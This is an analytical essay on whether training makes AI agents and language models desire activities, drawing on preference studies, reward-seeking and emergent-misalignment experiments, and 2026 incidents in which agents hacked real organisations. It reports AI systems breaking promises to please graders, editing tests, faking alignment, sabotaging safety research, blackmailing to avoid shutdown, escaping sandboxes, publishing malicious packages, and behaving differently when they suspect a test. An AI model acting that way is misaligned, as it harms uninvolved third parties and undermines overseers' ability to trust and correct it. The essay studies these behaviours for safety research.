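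A proper test would start with agents that had learned to attack in a version of Gathering where apples are scarce. The experimenters would then stop the rival from picking up apples, so that removing it gained nothing, and count how often the agents still fired. Some copies of the agents would have frozen weights, and others would go on learning from apples alone. Each shot uses a step that could have gone towards an apple, so the learning copies should eventually stop firing. The experimenters would compare how long this takes with how long agents take to unlearn another useless action. A third group would get a small reward for every hit, to show how agents behave when attacking is an end in itself. The experimenters could also put the rival behind a gate and see whether an agent would leave its apples to open the gate. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides much faster versions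 of games of this kind, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Desire or habit in a frozen network

If the frozen copies kept firing, that would be no better evidence of desire than the frozen corridor agent's walks to the missing food. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", because the learning method they used is a leading theory of how animals form habits.

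Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish an agent with a goal from a device that follows a fixed rule of response. They compare how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it would be under a fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, the comparison favoured a goal by odds of millions to one. However, the researchers had generated those paths by hand to imitate a misgeneralising agent, and the fixed rules could respond only to the square directly ahead. The method therefore doesn't rule out a habit that responds to the whole screen, which a trained network could have.

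The maze agents do more than replay old movements. They find their way through mazes they have never seen, choose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, and change course when someone edits the target in the network. But they are flexible only about how to reach the target, and seem to pursue it whether or not it is still worth reaching. In the keys and chests experiment, the whole maze was on the screen, so the agent could see that it had more keys than it could use, yet it kept collecting them. Radioman is similar, since he could presumably find his way round a strange house to get to the radio.

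These agents have a limited desire in the looser, functional sense. They persist without reward, and they sometimes pass up the reward for the proxy. Nobody has shown that they will learn something new to get access to the activity. The rebound test can't work on Langosco's agents because their networks have no memory and respond only to the current screen, so a period without keys has no effect on them afterwards.

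For the same reason, these agents can't learn during a test that keys no longer earn reward. A better subject would be an agent that remembers earlier rounds and has trained in worlds where attacking sometimes earns reward and sometimes doesn't. If it had learned to tell these worlds apart and still attacked rivals when attacking earned nothing, habit would be a much less convincing explanation.

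## Training experiments with language models

Language models are better subjects than the maze agents for testing several of the five signs, because researchers can tell a model in one sentence that a task no longer earns reward, and can offer it a choice of tasks in plain words. But it is harder to separate the effects of a language model's training, which begins with pretraining on a huge range of text, continues with examples that teach the model to act as a helpful assistant, and usually ends with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. To isolate the effect of one activity, researchers add fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They then compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, or with a copy trained differently.

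Training a language model on a task might make it want the task, want high scores or play a different character. It might instead only make the model more skilled or less careful.

### Which tasks models choose

Assistants do a lot of dull work, and developers often reward them in training for doing it. If practice and reward were enough to make a model want an activity, models should be fairly keen on dull work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models choices between tasks and had them start the ones they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks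 than for creative tasks that required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything. Questions that asked them to explain concepts came next, and those that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements came last. Writing quality may explain part of the preference for leisure questions, because a language model wrote them while people wrote the rest, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

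The models' use of free time tells us more. Each wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, and 336 of the 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Few were informative or instructive, although most of what models write for users is. With a computer and web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Making the pictures takes some programming, so heavy training on code may have influenced that choice. But the models mostly did not return to their usual work when nobody assigned it, which is what we would expect if training had given them the skill without the desire.

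Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models that had only been pretrained, so they could not tell which preferences came from later training. People also dislike sorting lists and write essays about memory, so a model could have picked up both tendencies from their writing.

A model's choices may also depend on what it thinks the experiment is about. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 could move between rooms that it was expected to like or dislike. It often stopped in the hallways to write diary entries, and it alternated between the two kinds of room, describing this as a test of its beliefs. In pilot runs, it often suggested that the setting was a test of its reasoning, psychology or ethics.

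### Choosing an outcome without working for it

High Runner mice ran far when they had a wheel but would not press a lever to get a short run. Language models show a similar gap between what they choose and what they will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the others.

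The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

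The models could have done better work, since their entries won 77% of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. The models also took some account of the sponsor, since entries written to fund something harmful won only about 40% of the time against entries with no sponsor. But a ranking that predicts nearly every choice seems to have had no effect on how well the models worked.

These outcomes were lives saved and policies adopted rather than chances to do a favourite task, so a model might still work for access to an activity. But the result does show that a consistent preference in a questionnaire is poor evidence that a model would work for what it prefers.

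### A taste for spreadsheets

No published study seems to have measured how much a model prefers a task, trained it to do that task, and then measured the preference again. The closest experiment, in *Story Imprinting* (2026), trained a model on stories about a task. The researchers generated conversations in which one person helps another with spreadsheets or comforts them through a hard time, then added narration. In one set of 4,000 stories, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked giving comfort. In another set it suggested the reverse, and in a third it suggested neither. The helper never stated a preference and always gave good advice.

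The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model Kimi-K2.6 to write these stories, then asked each copy to choose between tasks. They also tested a pair of task types that the stories had not included.

| Stories in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
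| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

All three sets of stories contained competent advice about spreadsheets, but two of them shifted the model's preference in opposite directions. The preference followed the helper's apparent attitude, and neutral stories about the same work had only a small effect. The shift also spread to other analytical tasks, which would be more likely if training had changed the model's character than if it had produced a taste for one practised activity.

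This experiment still falls short of the one we would want, because the model practised writing stories, not making spreadsheets, and only had to state its choice. A better test would use reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model to sort lists and another to write metaphors. The researchers would measure both copies' choices before and after training, tell them that nobody would grade the work, and see whether either would do something tiresome to get the task it was trained on.

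Researchers could also ask the models what they want. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data can, and that their predictions change when researchers change the behaviour. Self-reports may therefore provide some information about the effects of training. But a person can accurately predict that they will open a beer after work without wanting one, so a correct self-prediction does not show whether the behaviour comes from desire or habit.

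### Siding with the grader

A model that wants high scores is hard to distinguish from one that wants to do what people ask, because graders usually reward what people ask for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by making models believe that graders rewarded something other than what people wanted.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one programming style and users who preferred another. For the second copy, the preferences were reversed. The styles differed only trivially, such as in using single or double quotation marks, so neither was the right answer. The researchers taught the models these claims through training because a capable model might recognise them as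 a test if they appeared in a prompt. The grader and users needed to have different preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference assumed that the other shared it.

If *R* is the share of programs written in style *f*, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where the logit of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. Suppose a model uses double quotation marks in 80% of programs when it believes the grader likes them and users don't, and in 50% when it believes the reverse. The measure is then 1.39. It would be zero for a model that gave the two parties equal weight, and negative for one that sided with users.

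To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests its results had the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages favoured the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, which side the model favoured changed little, so it was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

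Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
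| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% figure is the most important evidence on whether the model wanted to finish the task. In that condition, the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the tool was still available. A model with a strong desire to finish for its own sake should have kept breaking its promise whatever the grader approved of. This is close to outcome devaluation, and the late model responded as the rats did when their food became worthless. Finishing seems to have been largely a means to the grader's approval. The documents may also have reminded the model of honesty in general, but both sets discussed honesty, so this can't easily explain the difference in their effects.

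The model might have wanted approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being retrained, and Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. Researchers would need to test whether the model still tried to please a grader whose verdict could no longer affect it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the model looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of runs, at both early and late stages. This resembles seeking new occasions for approval, but knowing how the marking works is useful for almost any goal.

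The results come from a single run of one model, and the increase was clear on some coding tests but uncertain on others. Since vigji found no such increase in Olmo 3, it is too early to expect it in every model. But the method also detected a difference in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to pass by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had evidently learned more from the training than how to edit them.

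### Insecure code and the security class

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised violence, gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should rule over people. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task.

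The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose those questions because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In the most important control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

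Both models were trained to write the same insecure code. If that practice had created a drive that then spread to other kinds of harm, both models should have changed, but only the one that had deceived its users did. The results differed because writing the code implied malice when it meant secretly putting flaws into a stranger's program, and helpfulness when it meant supplying examples for a class.

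The control doesn't rule out the possibility that both models acquired a narrower desire to write insecure code, which the questions about violence and power would not have revealed. To find out, researchers would have to let both models choose between secure and insecure solutions when the user had no preference.

Training a model to cheat for a high score can have similar effects. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. In some examples, the assistant stuffed its writing with words that the grader was counting. After this training, GPT-4.1 preferred less knowledgeable graders, wrote scoring rules that favoured itself, and gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Choosing a less knowledgeable grader is a new way of getting a high score, so it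 is some evidence that the model desired high scores rather than just having a habit of padding essays. But the misaligned answers suggest that the model's character had also changed.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and found the same pattern. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to do either.

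### Characters and their preferences

The usual explanation of these results is that fine-tuning changes which of the many characters learned in pretraining the model plays by default. On this persona account, training on hidden flaws makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, with that character's opinions and aims. Miles Wang's team at OpenAI (2025) found internal features in GPT-4o that supported this account. One was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

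A model's preferences also seem to depend on the character it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in Gemma-3-27B that predicted which of two tasks it would choose. By adding the pattern where the model processed one task and subtracting it where it processed the other, they raised the chance of it choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The pattern was normally stronger for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but this reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

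So the model can rank tasks quite differently without further training. If fine-tuning on insecure code changes the default character, it could change many task preferences at once, even if the model never came to want to write insecure code in particular. However, Gilg and colleagues changed the character with a prompt, not by fine-tuning. Their pattern also predicted the evil character's choices only weakly, so characters probably share only part of the mechanism behind their choices.

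Other experiments in *Story Imprinting* show that a model can take on one trait without changing its whole character. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful person gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In another experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was trained on stories about helpful characters with one odd habit and dismissive characters with another. In situations that called for the habits, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. A simple version of the persona account, in which training only selects among ready-made characters, doesn't easily explain a helpful assistant that turns harmful only when insulted.

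### How often the change appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on secure code, since any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions. One sentence began with someone the writer had trusted betraying them. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with the writer ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code had the writer threaten the person with a gun.

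GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. With only two runs each, Schreiber and Goldstein may have missed weaker effects, but learning to write bad code does not automatically change a model's character.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models score worse. This is weaker evidence because many of the sentences were about harm and safety, so the models may partly have been repeating what they had learned.

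### When training only wears away restraint

Harmless training can also lead to harmful behaviour. Dongyoon Hahm and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to carry out ordinary tasks as agents, such as navigating websites. Afterwards the models were more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them, although the training examples contained no malice. There is little reason to infer a desire for harm, because the models were doing what users asked, as they had just been trained to do. The effect of their earlier training to refuse had probably weakened, or did not extend to tasks carried out with tools.

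Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. In its fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Two findings fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude, and further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour.

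### What changes the outcome

The security-class control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) in which this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. When MacDiarmid's team told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the broader misalignment disappeared. If the cheating itself had created a general desire to do harm, changing the wording should not have made so much difference.

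The remedy is incomplete, because the right prompt can bring back much of the suppressed behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on how common remedies can leave misalignment in place but make it appear only in response to particular cues. A developer who tested such a model without those cues would think the problem was solved.

Stopping fine-tuning early can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that led to misalignment, that copy had already learned 93% of the task on average. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, it came after only 8 of 40 steps. For a while, these models could write insecure code about as well as they ever would, with no detectable change in character. This is the closest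 these experiments come to showing skill without desire, although the sentences would not have revealed a liking for the code itself.

Early stopping didn't work for medical advice, where misalignment on the same sentences appeared well before the models had learned the task. It may also leave models vulnerable to prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein used such prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one.

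Kutasov and colleagues tried to change Claude Sonnet 4's reasons as well as its actions. The model misbehaved in 22% of trials across three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The correct action was the same in both sets of examples, so most of the improvement came from the explanations.

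An even less similar set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did better. A small set of them reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, although the assistant in them never faced temptation itself. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

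These results resemble the spreadsheet experiment, in which the helper's attitude had more effect than the work. Training on temptations much like those in the tests improved the test results but did little to improve the model's behaviour in a broader audit, so a good score can mislead. Training on advice improved both. Anthropic ran all of these tests itself, mostly on its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that teaching reasons would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

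## Incidents in which AI agents pursued a task past its limits

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to the agents' tasks. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Nobody designed these cases to reveal what a model wants, and they lack the controls of the training experiments, but the agents did real damage over many hours and left detailed records of their reasoning.

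An agent that attacks the wrong system may desire hacking for its own sake, may be trying hard to complete whatever task it has, or may be mistaken about where it is. If it desires hacking for its own sake, we should expect it to attack without being asked, continue after it has succeeded, and choose an attack even when an easier legitimate path is open.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information, called the flag. The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. No prompt specified which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in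 released products.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. It wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

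An internal research model lost its target when the test system shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere, concluded that the internet it had reached was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to abort seven more times during the session, and also broke into a third party's machine.

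Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model expected its fictional target to install the package. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems, all probably security firms' scanners, installed the package, and the model used credentials from one scanner to enter that firm's database.

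Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the environment was real. When it met PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that such an upload would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the model treated the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

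Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1%. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the original model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access and the fresh copies hadn't. But the prompt can't explain why the model's answers changed as the run went on. When researchers stopped the record soon after the model had committed to the upload and asked about real-world effects, it acknowledged them in as many as 88% of answers. When they asked at the point where it published the package, it almost never did.

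In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models wrote that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now classed the behaviour as two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours evidence that justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

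### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger break-in. In July, agents working under reduced safeguards on a set of 898 hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment. They exchanged messages through a shared software server and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, in search of material that would help them pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

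*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a model doing research bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model completed its task by spending from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both models had questioned whether they should go ahead.

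The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In some cases agents made up false personas online or tried to slip harmful code into open-source software, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and hadn't told them not to use it.

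Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The behaviour is therefore not unique to one company's training.

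Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents that had less to do with hacking. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. In some cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged these actions much less severe than the break-ins, but it stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

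### Was it a mistake?

To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents many times with small changes. The replays start from different points, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Change to the replay | Carried on without the change | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | About 45% | About 45% |
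| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems were in scope, just before it acted | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

If the models acted only because they mistook real targets for simulated ones, correcting the mistake should have stopped them, and sometimes it did. After a message stated that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When it saw only signs of a real network, it said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11% without them, but it acted about as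 often either way.

Opus 4.7 was right about whether the company was real but wrong about whether it had permission to act. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted. Since one follow-up question was enough to correct the mistake, a lack of information doesn't explain it very well. The model could have asked itself the same question, but the answer would have interfered with finishing the task.

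### Appetite for hacking or a push to finish

In the four Claude cases, the model was prompted to break in, so the attacks are poor evidence of a desire to hack. Tasks unrelated to hacking are more informative. Anthropic simulated ordinary software jobs that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs. So models do sometimes attack without being asked, but here they had no other way to finish the job. A drive to finish the task also explains the form-filling and the link shorteners, which a desire to hack doesn't.

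None of the four Claude sessions ended with a captured flag, so they can't show whether the models would have continued after succeeding. Many of the Hugging Face agents kept attacking for days after finding their flag by cheating, but they believed they hadn't yet passed. They had read about the test online and thought its grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. Their persistence therefore looks more like the reward-seeking found in training experiments than a liking for hacking itself.

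Other behaviour in the same incident is harder to explain this way. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". This is the closest any of these incidents comes to a means turning into an end. However, the credentials were useful to other agents that were still stuck, and OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another's messages. A better test would be whether these agents kept collecting credentials once no agent had an unsolved task.

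Training had also given the main model in that incident some reason to hack. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour. Credit assignment could make the model want to do what was rewarded as a means, but it could equally produce a skill or a habit.

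Most of the models turned to outside targets only after they had run out of legitimate options. Opus 4.7 had failed against its assigned target, the research model's target had disappeared, and the early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit. In another replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. Every time, it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was down. A model with a strong desire to hack would have had little reason to quit while there were still systems to attack. The result also counts against a strong desire to finish for its own sake, though less clearly, because nothing was left to finish once the target was gone.

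Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. Within the first 70 of its nearly 1,900 actions, it settled on publishing the package, before exhausting other approaches. When researchers added a filter that blocked its dangerous actions, it often tried something similar, whereas Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. But the exercise may have been designed around such a package, in which case Mythos 5 was pursuing a sensible solution in the wrong place.

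Habit may also have contributed. The reminder about scope usually stopped Mythos 5 when it was the latest message, but it lost much of its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this momentum and also saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. But habit can at most explain why the model didn't reconsider, because a fixed routine couldn't have found a way around so many obstacles to opening an account.

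A push to complete the task, helped by a bias towards interpretations that let the work continue, fits most of the details. Training that rewards stopping seems to weaken that bias. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few early exercises of this kind, including some that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. A later experimental copy trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

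### How often agents do this

Incident reports usually give the number of failures but not the number of opportunities for failure. The UK test is an exception, with Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs. That search doesn't give a useful rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access, and far fewer would have combined it with an impossible task and vague limits. Nobody knows how often that combination occurs in ordinary use.

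The published cases aren't a representative sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an independent evaluator, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. This split probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't disclose that its agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki until outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there.

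The known cases may also exaggerate how often agents escape to complete a task, because some motives are easier to detect than others. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's models had left their sandboxes largely to report that they had finished requested work. Those reports were how the company noticed. An agent that got out for some other reason might not have told anyone.

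Outsiders also can't check what training rewarded. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of the reinforcement-learning episodes it examined across five models, and they didn't become more common as training went on.

Controlled tests at least have a known number of trials. In Anthropic's simulated software jobs, attempts to get out of the sandbox fell from 59% of runs for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

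But Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise a test and behave better during it than they would elsewhere. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never tries to get out in those, but tries in half of the rest. It would try in 5% of all test runs, but in 50% of runs in real work if it suspected nothing there.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Such a model might do less harm in surroundings it recognised as real. The drop in escape attempts from 59% to 0% is large, but nobody can use it to estimate the rate in real use without knowing how each model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

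## Systems built to fight or kill: what the evidence implies

Whether a weapon could come to want to attack depends mainly on what kind of AI controls it. A target classifier labels what a camera or radar picks up. A combat policy learns by reinforcement learning to fly, chase and shoot. A general language model adapted for military work answers questions, drafts plans and sometimes operates other software. One weapon can contain more than one of these. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes an interceptor drone with a program that draws a box around the target in the camera image and a separate network that turns this information into throttle and steering commands.

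| System | What training rewards | Conditions for a drive | What an unwanted drive would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target classifier | Correct labels | Almost none, because it takes no actions | Nothing recognisable as a drive, only wrong labels |
| Combat policy | Position, pursuit, hits and survival | Late rewards, and means that nearly always pay in training | Chasing or firing when an attack gains nothing |
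| Adapted language model | Matching example answers, or a grader's score | Many learned characters and concepts, sometimes with tools and long tasks | Favouring attack over better options, or looking for targets nobody asked about |

A classifier has no desires, but its mistakes can still get people killed. Suppose it recognises 95% of real targets and mislabels 2% of everything else as targets. If one object in 1,000 is a target, it will flag about 21 harmless objects for every real target it finds. These mistakes don't come from motives, so the remedy is better data and a person who checks what it flags.

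Combat policies come closest to the agents in the boxes experiment. A win arrives after thousands of steps, so engineers reward the steps that lead to it. Language models often get no such training, even when they are meant for soldiers. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers generated from military documents, until it roughly matched GPT-5 on military questions. Learning to answer such questions gives a model little reason to want an attack, whereas a model that planned strikes and was scored on each one would have more reason to want them.

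### What one air-combat agent earned reward for

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came second and beat an expert human pilot 5–0. The agent consists of three networks with different fighting styles and a fourth that chooses between them ten times a second. Each network trained on some of these eight reward terms.

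| What the term scores | Reward or penalty | Means or end |
|---|---|---|
| Being away from the opponent's tail | Penalty | Means |
| Pointing the nose away from the opponent | Penalty | Means |
| Pointing at the opponent from directly behind | Reward | Means |
| Closing in from behind | Reward | Means |
| Holding the opponent in the gun's aim | Reward | Means, though the simulator counts this as damage |
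| Being in the opponent's aim | Penalty | Survival |
| Flying too low | Penalty | Survival |
| Coming too close from behind | Penalty | Means, since it prevents overshooting |

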